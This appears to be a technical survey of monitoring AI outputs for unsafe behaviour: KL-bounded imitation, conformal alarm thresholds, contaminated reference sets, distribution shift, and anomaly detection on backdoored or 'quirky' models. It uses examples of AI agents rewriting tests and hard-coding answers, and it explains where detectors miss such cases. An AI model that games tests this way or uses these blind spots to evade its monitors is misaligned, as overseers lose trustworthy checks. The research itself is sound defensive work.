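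An imitator can't rule out everything that the people it imitates would never do. Suppose they would never delete a user's files, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.1% because there isn't enough evidence to exclude it. A target model that deletes files 0.1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the imitator. Its divergence from the people is infinite, because they never delete files.

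The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the behaviour of the people it imitates, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that acts like the people, there is a slightly longer one that acts like them until some new event occurs and then maximizes reward. If the event has never happened, past behaviour can't distinguish the two programs. The imitator must therefore still give the longer one some weight, and a target model can adopt that program's behaviour with only a limited KL divergence from the imitator. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the divergence is at most about 20 bits, or a probability ratio of roughly a million, however long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

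Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get positive-sounding replies from the student, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. (One nat corresponds to a ratio of e, or about 2.7.) The teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, and continuing it used little. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

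A budget of 10 nats over a 256-token conversation corresponds to a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, although it averages only 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would stay silent in this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the target model had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. With the total budget fixed, longer conversations did not make empty replies less frequent.

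The result is consistent with the cε bound, but it shows that both c and ε can be larger than a developer expects. The imitator's ε for a behaviour may be far higher than that of the people it imitates, and a divergence that looks small per token can add up to a large c. A limit on the average is also weaker than a limit on every output. A KL budget of 10 nats would allow a behaviour with a trusted probability of one in a million to occur in about 76% of outputs. Rejecting every output with a ratio above e¹⁰ would keep accepted cases of that behaviour below 2.3%.

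The argument should be read with caution. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal imitator is unrealistic and that their experiment did not confirm the whole theory. The theory would require silence to be simple because it earned the most reward, but in the experiment it was simple for other reasons. The outcome was also poor teaching rather than a catastrophe. And the argument matters less if a developer can show directly that the trusted model has a low ε, instead of inferring it from the people the model imitates, though this is difficult to show for situations that neither the people nor the model have encountered.

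As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give deletion probabilities of 0.1%, 0.05% and zero, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, a model that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people.

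Nobody has an efficient way to build such an imitator for large language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant explanation.

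## Setting the alarm threshold, and unsafe cases in the reference set

Each of these detectors scores an output, and the developer must decide how high a score should raise an alarm. The developer can't tell from a Mahalanobis distance of 35 or a probability ratio of 150 how often safe outputs score that high. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that a threshold's false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is in use, and that frequent false alarms erode people's trust in the system. A developer can estimate the rate beforehand from references not used to fit the detector, but unsafe cases among those references distort the estimate.

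### The conformal p-value

Suppose the developer fits the detector on part of the reference set and holds out the other n references. The *conformal p-value* of a new output is

p = (1 + number of held-out references that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The developer chooses a target false-alarm rate α, and the detector flags the output if p is at most α. If 4 of 999 held-out references score at least as high as the new output, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector flags this output at α = 1% but not at α = 0.1%.

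For a safe output, the chance of a flag is at most α. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short proof. The proof requires the new output to be *exchangeable* with the n held-out references, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same source. The new output's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1, and p is that rank divided by n + 1. At most a fraction α of the ranks give p ≤ α, and ties only make p larger.

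The guarantee holds for any detector, even a poor one. A detector that gave random scores would still flag at most a share α of safe outputs, but it would flag unsafe outputs at the same rate.

Exchangeability fails if reviewers verify mainly easy transcripts or if the traffic changes after they finish. The developer can check for this by computing p-values for newly verified safe outputs. If exchangeability holds, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Araz and Spannowsky treat an uneven spread as direct evidence that exchangeability has failed.

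With n held-out references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs at least 999 of them. With fewer, the detector can't flag any output at that rate, however strange. If a developer has 300 verified transcripts and fits the detector on half of them, 150 are left to hold out, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/151, or 0.66%.

PU classifiers need an extra step because they train on the pool. A classifier may memorize the pool's safe outputs as pool outputs and score them as more suspicious than the held-out references, which were not in its training data. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes AdaDetect, which mixes the held-out references into the pool before training. The classifier then trains on the references in the same way as on the pool's safe outputs, so the two groups' scores are comparable.

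### How much the false-alarm rate can vary

The guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, but a developer has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use a known result to show how far the false-alarm rate for one set can differ from α. If no scores are tied, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

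With 1,000 held-out references and α = 1%, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of reference sets. With 999 references and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest held-out score, and the actual rate is above 0.1% for 37% of reference sets and above 0.3% for 5%.

A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than α needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

held-out references. This is 59 for a 5% rate and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that they hold at every threshold with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 references and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%.

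*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much these limits can matter for agents. Gao used AgentDojo to test probes, which predict unsafe behaviour from a model's activations. Ten attempts at the same task made up one case, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other probes, with thresholds meant for a 10% rate, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases, and therefore considers the test too small for firm conclusions.

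On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, the AUROC was 0.874, but Gao's procedure had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold. The formula above requires 29 even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

Scoring more steps in a session also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor scores ten independent steps in a safe session, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 40% of such sessions will have at least one alarm. The developer can avoid this by comparing each session's highest score with the highest scores from the reference sessions. Ten attempts at one task then count as only one reference, so it is much harder to collect 999 references.

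### Checking many outputs at once

With a fixed α, the number of false alarms grows with the pool, while the number of genuine alarms depends on how many unsafe outputs there are. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged outputs, which is known as the *false discovery rate*. For a pool of m outputs and a target share q, it works as follows:

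1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/m.
3. Flag the i outputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose there are 999 held-out references, q is 10%, and the pool is the one in which 380 of the 1,000 transcripts contain rewritten test files. If all 380 tampered transcripts have the minimum p-value of 0.1% and the other 620 look honest, the procedure flags everything with a p-value up to about 4%. It flags all 380 tampered transcripts and about 25 of the others, so about 6% of the alarms are false.

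If only five transcripts were tampered with, the fifth p-value would have to be at most 0.05%, which is impossible with 999 references. The developer would need at least 1,999. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* also notes that the number of held-out references is a much tighter constraint when anomalies are rare.

The p-values in a pool are not independent, because they all use the same held-out references. If those references happen to have low scores, every new output looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, with an average false discovery rate of at most πq. Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether the pool contains any outliers, needs a correction, which they provide. Without it, for large samples with a pool three times the size of the held-out set, a test designed to give a false alarm 5%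 of the time gives one 20.5% of the time.

The false discovery rate is an average, so the actual share of false alarms in one pool may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on that share that hold for all thresholds at once, so a developer can choose a threshold after seeing the results. A developer can also use several detectors on the same output. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) computes a conformal p-value for each of several scores and compares the p-values with ranked thresholds, using a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for dependence.

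### How unsafe references raise the threshold

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 held-out references are unsafe, and that the detector scores every unsafe output higher than any safe one. With α = 1%, it flags a new output only if its score is above the tenth-highest held-out score. If all the references were safe, the detector would catch every unsafe output. But here the tenth-highest score belongs to one of the 20 unsafe references. A new unsafe output of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among them, and the detector catches it only if it ranks in the top ten. The detection rate therefore falls from 100% to 10/21, or about 48%.

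The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of unsafe references.

| Unsafe references in 1,000 | Detection rate, α = 1% | Actual false-alarm rate, α = 1% | Detection rate, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 2% |

A few unsafe references do little harm at a 1% false-alarm target because nine references can be above the threshold. At 0.1%, none can, and a single unsafe reference halves the detection rate. The false-alarm rate also falls, so a developer who monitors only false alarms might think the detector has improved.

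Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this. With n₀ safe and n₁ unsafe held-out references, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of unsafe references that score at or below the threshold. In the example with 20 unsafe references, F is 11/20, and the bound is 0.1%. If the detector is so poor that all 20 score below the threshold, F is 1 and the bound rises only to 1.02%. Contamination of the held-out references alone therefore can't raise the false-alarm rate by much when the contaminated share is small, but it can greatly reduce detection.

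### Relabelling the most suspicious references

Deleting the highest-scoring references to remove unsafe cases also removes safe references that are merely unusual. If all 1,000 references were safe and the developer deleted the top 20, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2.9%.

Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, in which people check the references with the highest scores and remove only the unsafe ones. In the example with 20 unsafe references, checking the top ten would raise the detection rate from 48% to about 90%, and checking the top 20 would restore it to 100%.

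They tested this on images, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the normal class and six other image collections as the outliers. Each test used 3,000 held-out references and a false-alarm target of 1%, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the detection rate relative to the untreated reference set, followed by the actual false-alarm rate.

| Treatment of the held-out references | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
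|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 0.8% | 1.00 / 0.5% | 1.00 / 0.4% |
| All outliers removed (ideal case) | 1.17 / 1.0% | 1.55 / 1.0% | 1.96 / 0.9% |
| Highest scores deleted without checking | 1.66 / 1.7% | 2.79 / 2.7% | 4.16 / 3.6% |
| 50 highest scores checked (Label-Trim) | 1.17 / 1.0% | 1.52 / 1.0% | 1.79 / 0.8% |
| Only the safe ones among 50 random references kept | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |

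Checking the 50 most suspicious references recovered most of the lost detection, even with 150 outliers in the held-out set. Checking 50 random references to build a small, clean set was useless, because the smallest possible p-value was then about 2%. A developer with a large set of doubtful references and little time for review should therefore check the most suspicious ones rather than start again with a small sample.

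The theorem for Label-Trim covers at most α(n + 1) checks, which is 30 in this experiment. With 50 checks, the false-alarm rate stayed near or below the target, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The method also assumes that reviewers label everything they check correctly. If reviewers admitted the unsafe references because they couldn't recognise them, the same reviewers are likely to miss them again.

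### How unsafe references change the scores

In the same experiment, outliers also made up 1% to 5% of the training data, but this had little effect on detection. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers and none were removed from the held-out references, the detection rate fell from 27% to 14% as contamination rose from 1% to 5%. With all outliers removed from those references, it fell only from about 32% to 30%. However, the detector used features from a pre-trained network and took only one setting, a cut-off for large activations, from the contaminated data. Bashari and colleagues tested an isolation forest, a detector fitted directly to the contaminated data, on space-shuttle measurements and found that it became worse at separating outliers as contamination increased.

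One-class models that learn what is normal entirely from the references are more vulnerable to unsafe cases among them. With nearest-neighbour scoring and k = 10, ten similar tampered transcripts in the reference set are enough to make an eleventh look normal. A one-class SVM with ν = 0.05 can leave at most 15 of 300 references outside its boundary. If 20 of the 300 are tampered, at least five must be inside or on the boundary, and new transcripts close to them will probably pass.

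Mahalanobis distance has a stricter limit. If a share c of the references is an unsafe cluster with the same spread as the safe outputs, the cluster pulls the mean towards itself and increases the variance in its own direction. However far away the cluster is, its separation from the safe outputs adds at most (1 − c)/c to the average squared distance of its members. With c = 5%, this limit is 19. That is hard to notice if the safe embeddings are Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, because their squared distances then have a standard deviation of about 45. With c = 1%, the limit is 99, or about two standard deviations.

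Keenan and colleagues measured how contamination of the trusted set affects functional attribution, which correlates the effects of changes to a model's parameters on new inputs with their effects on trusted inputs. They used an image classifier with a backdoor and added images containing the backdoor trigger to the trusted set. The table gives AUROCs for two ways of combining the correlations. One averages them over all trusted images, and the other averages them within each image class and takes the highest average.

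| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so in this test contamination mattered only when it was the same kind as the cases to detect. The class-based version was better with a clean set but worse with 5% contamination. This is probably because the model assigns all triggered images to one class, where they make up far more than 5% of the examples.

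These results are encouraging, but they come from one image model and one backdoor. They are also AUROC scores, which don't reflect how contamination affects the threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the trusted set or adapting it to the running statistics of new scores. The first option can still have the threshold problem described above. The second makes the threshold depend on the pool again, so a large share of unsafe outputs could raise it.

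### PU learning with contaminated references

PU learning can tolerate more contamination because it looks for outputs that are more common in the pool than in the reference set. Suppose a share c of the references is unsafe, with the same mix of unsafe outputs as the pool. The distribution of the references is then

p_R(x) = (1 − c) p_S(x) + c p_N(x).

Let r be p_N(x)/p_S(x), which is high for outputs that are typical of unsafe behaviour. Dividing p_R by the pool's distribution gives

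p_R(x)/p_U(x) = [(1 − c) + c r] / [π + (1 − π) r].

As r increases from zero, this ratio moves steadily from (1 − c)/π towards c/(1 − π). It decreases if the unsafe share is higher in the pool than in the reference set (c < 1 − π), and the ranking is then the same as with clean references. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the classifier has nothing to learn. If the reference set has the higher unsafe share, the ranking is reversed.

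This holds at the population level, with unlimited data and a perfect classifier. In practice, contamination makes the difference harder to learn. If 10% of the pool is unsafe, clean references give a ratio of 1.11 for certainly safe outputs and 0 for certainly unsafe ones. With 5% contamination the ratios are 1.06 and 0.50, and with 9% they are 1.01 and 0.90. Contamination also raises the estimate of the safe share. At 5%, the usual upper limit is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the developer would think that about 5% of the pool is unsafe when 10% is.

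The derivation also assumes that every kind of unsafe output is equally likely to enter the reference set, but reviewers are much more likely to miss some kinds than others. Suppose they draw references from the same traffic as the pool of 1,000 transcripts, and they reject every transcript with rewritten tests but can't recognise hard-coded answers. Honest transcripts and those with hard-coded answers then enter in the same ratio as in the pool, 600 to 20, so the reference set is 96.8% honest and 3.2% hard-coded.

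The ratio of reference share to pool share is 1.61 for both honest transcripts (0.968/0.60) and hard-coded answers (0.032/0.02). So the classifier can't separate the two groups, even with more data, although 40% of the pool is unsafe and only 3.2% of the reference set is.

In a mostly safe pool, an unsafe kind that is equally common in both sets is almost impossible to detect. Suppose hard-coded answers make up 2% of both sets, and rewritten tests make up 1% of the pool and none of the references. The ratio of reference share to pool share is 1 for hard-coded answers and 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01, for honest transcripts. The condition on the overall unsafe shares is met, but a 1% difference is too small to find in a realistic sample. If hard-coding were the only unsafe behaviour, the ratio would be exactly 1 for both, and the comparison could not detect hard-coding at all.

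### What verification can establish

Suppose reviewers read n transcripts drawn at random from a large collection and find none unsafe. If a share u of the collection is unsafe, the chance of this is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives u ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe share. Reading 300 transcripts without finding an unsafe one therefore shows only that the share is probably below 1%. With 3,000 transcripts, the bound falls to 0.1%. The same calculation gives the figure of 59 references for a 5% false-alarm rate.

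The bound helps a developer decide how much review a threshold needs. If a developer takes 1,000 references from traffic that a monitor has accepted, and reviewers find no unsafe cases in a random 300, the full set could still contain about ten. According to the table of detection rates, ten unsafe cases would reduce detection to 91% at a 1% false-alarm target and to 9% at a 0.1% target. For the stricter target, the reviewers would have to read the whole set.

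Reading everything doesn't remove all contamination either, because reviewers make mistakes. If 5% of the traffic is unsafe and they catch 90% of it, about 0.5% of the transcripts they approve are unsafe. If 40% of the traffic is unsafe, that rises to about 6%. Missed cases also weaken the 3/n bound, which becomes 3/(hn) if reviewers recognise only a share h of unsafe transcripts. With h = 0.5, 300 clean reviews give a bound of 2%.

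A developer can estimate h by secretly adding known unsafe transcripts to the review queue. If reviewers catch all 59 added transcripts, the developer can be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of unsafe transcripts of that kind. This works only for failures the developer already knows about. If reviewers can't recognise hard-coded answers at all, h is zero for that behaviour, and they could approve 300 transcripts in a row even if 40% of them contained it.

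If the detector is meant to catch hard-coded answers, it is safer to collect references in an environment where the model can't see the tests, because reviewers then don't have to recognise hard-coding. But these transcripts may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and the p-value's guarantee applies only if the references are exchangeable with the safe outputs that the detector will check.

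## When deployment differs from the reference set

Reference sets go out of date. Suppose a developer verifies 300 coding transcripts in March, and by June people are using the same model for database migrations, which none of the 300 contain. The detector may flag many safe migrations because of *benign shift*, a change in safe outputs that the reference set does not cover. It can also make the opposite error and pass an unsafe output because it resembles the references, as the 20 programs with hard-coded answers do.

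Benign shift can cause many false alarms. If a detector flags 5% of familiar safe outputs and 80% of safe migrations, and migrations make up a fifth of safe traffic, the false-alarm rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 20%. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator may respond by loosening the threshold, which also lets more unsafe outputs pass. Verifying some migrations and adding them to the reference set would reduce the false alarms but would not help with the hard-coded programs.

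### Why more safe data does not reveal what is unsafe

Suppose the detector's only feature is the length of the final report, and half of all honest transcripts have short reports and half have long ones. If a pool of 1,000 transcripts includes 400 cheating ones, then 300 of the honest transcripts have short reports and 300 have long ones. If all the cheating transcripts have short reports, the best rule is to flag short reports, which makes 300 errors, all false alarms. If they all have long reports, the best rule is to flag long ones.

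The reference set contains only honest transcripts, so it is the same in both cases, and a one-class model fitted on it must apply the same rule in both. A rule that flags short reports makes 300 errors in the first case and 700 in the second. A rule that flags nothing makes 400 in each, and no other rule has a lower average. In one of the two cases, the model therefore makes at least 100 more errors than the best rule for that case, however large the reference set is.

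Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study this problem in general. "Out-of-distribution" examples are those from a different source than the training data, here the unsafe outputs. In their definition, detection is *learnable* if some algorithm A satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

S is a set of n safe examples, A(S) is the detector fitted on them, and R is the average loss on a mixture of safe and unsafe outputs. The minimum is over every detector h that the algorithm could have chosen. The same ε(n) has to hold for every combination of safe and unsafe distributions being considered. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed, because the safe and unsafe distributions may then overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024)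 extends the result to AUROC, so the difficulty is not only in choosing a threshold.

Fang and colleagues show that even when safe and unsafe outputs never overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the detector has a finite number of possible inputs. In that case, a detector can memorise every safe input it has seen and flag all others. With M possible inputs and n safe references, the expected false-alarm rate of this rule is at most M/(en), where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 possible inputs, about 37,000 references are enough for a 1% rate. But a 500-token output from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so the finite case offers no practical help with text.

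These theorems require an algorithm to work for every unsafe distribution under consideration, so a detector that fails this standard can still catch a particular model's misbehaviour. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when images differ clearly from the safe ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) derives a similar limit by extending the No Free Lunch theorem, a classical result that no learning method does well on every problem. It also gives algorithms for cases where learning is possible.

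The theorems cover methods that train on safe examples alone. A PU method also uses the pool. In the example with report lengths, it would flag the short reports because 70% of the pool has them, compared with half of the references. It would still raise the 300 false alarms, which only a better feature could prevent.

### A test with two unfamiliar domains

Chen and colleagues measured how benign shift affected their detectors, including FREQMASK-KM, which scores a response by its distance from the nearest cluster of safe activations. They added two harmless datasets that were not used to fit the detectors: HellaSwag, with 10,042 exercises in choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, and a set of 43,835 ordinary requests for help from HH-RLHF.

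FREQMASK-KM's AUROC fell from 0.76–0.94 in the main experiment to 0.27–0.75, and it did worse than chance on three of the six models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, it flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless responses.

How far the AUROC falls depends on how much of the safe traffic is new, and here more than half was. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 against familiar safe responses and 0.1 against new ones has a combined AUROC of 0.42 if 60% of the safe responses are new, but 0.82 if only 10% are.

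Chen and colleagues then corrected the scores with a small set of labels. For each cluster c, they replaced the score s with

g = a_c · s + b_c,

where a_c and b_c are numbers fitted to labelled examples in that cluster. Suppose a new harmless response in one cluster scores 8 and an unsafe response in another scores 5. If the fit subtracts 6 from scores in the first cluster and adds 2 in the second, the new scores are 2 and 7, which is the right order. Applying one increasing formula to all clusters could never change the order. Where a cluster has few labels, the method keeps a_c and b_c close to values fitted on all the labels together.

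The correction works because the unsafe responses and the new harmless ones were concentrated in different clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe responses, and one to three held half of the new harmless ones. No cluster was in both groups on any model.

The table gives the AUROC, followed by the false-alarm rate on the two new domains at the threshold described above. Calibration used labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the new harmless ones.

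| Method | Qwen2 1.5B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM, uncalibrated | 0.265 / 92.0% | 0.522 / 73.0% | 0.712 / 15.5% | 0.386 / 83.2% | 0.750 / 12.3% | 0.454 / 62.2% |
| FREQMASK-KM, calibrated | 0.986 / 0.2% | 0.973 / 1.2% | 0.978 / 1.5% | 0.985 / 0.3% | 0.969 / 4.1% | 0.962 / 2.6% |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA, calibrated | 0.985 / 0.0% | 0.990 / 0.2% | 0.987 / 0.5% | 0.981 / 0.7% | 0.982 / 0.7% | 0.976 / 0.4% |
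| Gaussian mixture, calibrated | 0.953 / 6.8% | 0.969 / 0.1% | 0.935 / 1.1% | 0.967 / 1.0% | 0.985 / 0.2% | 0.901 / 0.9% |
| Supervised probe | 0.977 / 7.0% | 0.981 / 1.8% | 0.967 / 4.5% | 0.975 / 3.2% | 0.975 / 1.7% | 0.953 / 3.5% |

After calibration, LEARNEDMASK-LORA had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe on all six models, and FREQMASK-KM did on four. The differences were small (0.023 or less). At the same threshold, calibrated FREQMASK-KM caught between 68% and 98% of unsafe responses, LEARNEDMASK-LORA between 84% and 98%, and the probe between 80% and 95%.

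The calibrated detectors no longer work from safe examples alone. Calibration used one per cent of the unsafe responses, or about 3,100, which is enough to train an ordinary classifier. The labels also came from the same datasets as the test, so the calibration data already included both new domains and every category of harm. The experiment shows that a developer can repair a detector with little effort after identifying a new domain and labelling examples from it. It doesn't measure how well the repaired detector would work on a third domain or a new kind of harm.

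Part of the improvement also reflects a weak starting point. Uncalibrated FREQMASK-KM caught 0% to 30% of unsafe responses in this test, compared with 26% to 68% in the main experiment. The new domains can't explain that difference, because the threshold depended only on familiar safe responses. It may have arisen because the main experiment weighted its three categories of harm equally, while this test pooled them.

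### Easy references and hard questions

Reviewers can usually verify easy tasks more reliably than hard ones, so a reference set is likely to contain too many easy cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to study this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer two-choice questions correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, when a Bob prompt asked whether a sum was right, the model accepted the sum only if its first digit was one too high. When a Bob prompt asked whether a city had more than 30,000 people, the model said yes if the city was in one of the ten most populous countries.

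The reference set contained Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both Alice's and Bob's answers to the hardest quarter, and the detector had to tell Alice's answers from Bob's. Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the model's answer from its activations, then applied Mahalanobis distance to the classifiers' outputs. Their best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95. Scores were lowest on tasks where the model behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

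A detector could do well on this test just by recognising a name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* therefore used 16 names for each role. The references contained four of Alice's names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve of Bob's. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

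The table gives AUROCs by task. The 2023 column gives the average over models for one of the two best versions of the original detector. The other two columns are for the local outlier factor, which the later study applied to activations.

| Task | 2023 study | Mistral 7B, varied names | Llama 3.1 8B, varied names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
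| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | not reported | 0.92 |
| City populations | not reported | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a review | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

EleutherAI, a research group involved in both studies, developed its methods with Mistral and held Llama back for a final check. On Llama, detection remained good for arithmetic but was poor for all the other tasks. Llama had not properly learned the two behaviours for three of these (hemisphere, sentence implication and science), so the low scores there are weak evidence against the detector. It had learned them for city populations and sentiment, but the detector still did little better than chance. EleutherAI concluded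 that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

The best explanation it found was the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance. Detection was good where this ratio was high, and Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's, although Llama answered more accurately on most tasks. Measuring the ratio requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so a developer without unsafe examples couldn't use it to predict whether a detector will work on a new model. Adding a second detector may not help much. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two methods mostly failed in the same places.

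Access to the unlabelled test data helped. A method that searches for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.85 for the local outlier factor. On Llama the gain was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79.

A detector can score highly without recognising faulty reasoning. Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the AUROC on that task was almost 1. The detector also separated the two roles about equally well whether or not their rules gave the same answer. It may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to how the model answered.

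AUROC also hides the effect of moving from easy to hard questions, because it compares Alice's hard questions only with Bob's hard ones. Suppose the easy references score about 1, Alice's hard answers about 10 and Bob's about 12. The AUROC could be perfect, but a threshold set on the easy references would flag every hard answer. EleutherAI found this kind of shift in Mistral's activations for the city task. One direction separated Alice from Bob, while another separated the easy references from Alice's hard questions, perhaps because it tracked city size. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult when a detector fitted on easy examples must also accept hard ones. Neither study reports a false-alarm rate for a threshold set on easy examples.

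### Adding newly verified examples

Developers can address benign shift most directly by verifying some of the new safe outputs and adding them to the reference set. How many they need depends on the detector. With nearest-neighbour scoring and k = 10, each new kind of output needs at least ten similar references. If a developer adds 12 migrations to 300 older transcripts, a one-class SVM with ν = 0.05 can leave up to 15 of the 312 outside its boundary, so it could still reject all the migrations.

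The held-out references that set the threshold need new examples too. Reviewers should draw them at random from the new traffic. If they check only migrations that raise alarms, the reference set will contain too many of the strangest migrations and too few ordinary ones.

Every addition to the reference set also enlarges the region the detector accepts. Adding examples of legitimate edits to test files would reduce false alarms on such edits, but would make tampering with tests look more normal. If the features can't distinguish the two, the developer gets fewer false alarms but more missed cases, as they would by loosening the threshold.

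### Separate references for each task

A behaviour may be normal in one task and suspicious in another. Suppose 30% of honest transcripts include an edit to a test file when the task is to repair tests, but only 1% do when the task is to add a feature. In a reference set with equal numbers of both, the figure is 15.5%. With a 5% false-alarm target, an edit during feature work would not look unusual compared with the whole set, but it would compared with feature work alone.

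A shared threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates across clusters. Chen and colleagues examined the 98 clusters on Llama 3 8B that contained at least ten safe responses. The threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses overall flagged none in 71 of these clusters and at least half in seven. A developer could use safe responses alone to set a threshold for each cluster, which would even out the false-alarm rates on familiar traffic.

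Using a separate reference set for each task requires many more examples. A 0.1% false-alarm rate requires at least 999 held-out references per task, so 20 tasks would require 19,980. A new task has no references, so reviewers would have to check its outputs until they had verified enough of them. The task label also has to come from a source that the target model can't influence. Otherwise, a model could tamper with tests and describe its job as test repair.

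### Reweighting the references

If the mixture of familiar tasks has changed but the outputs within each task have not, the developer can keep the old references and change their weights. Each reference x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_ref(x),

the ratio of how common such an output is in current safe traffic to how common it is in the reference set.

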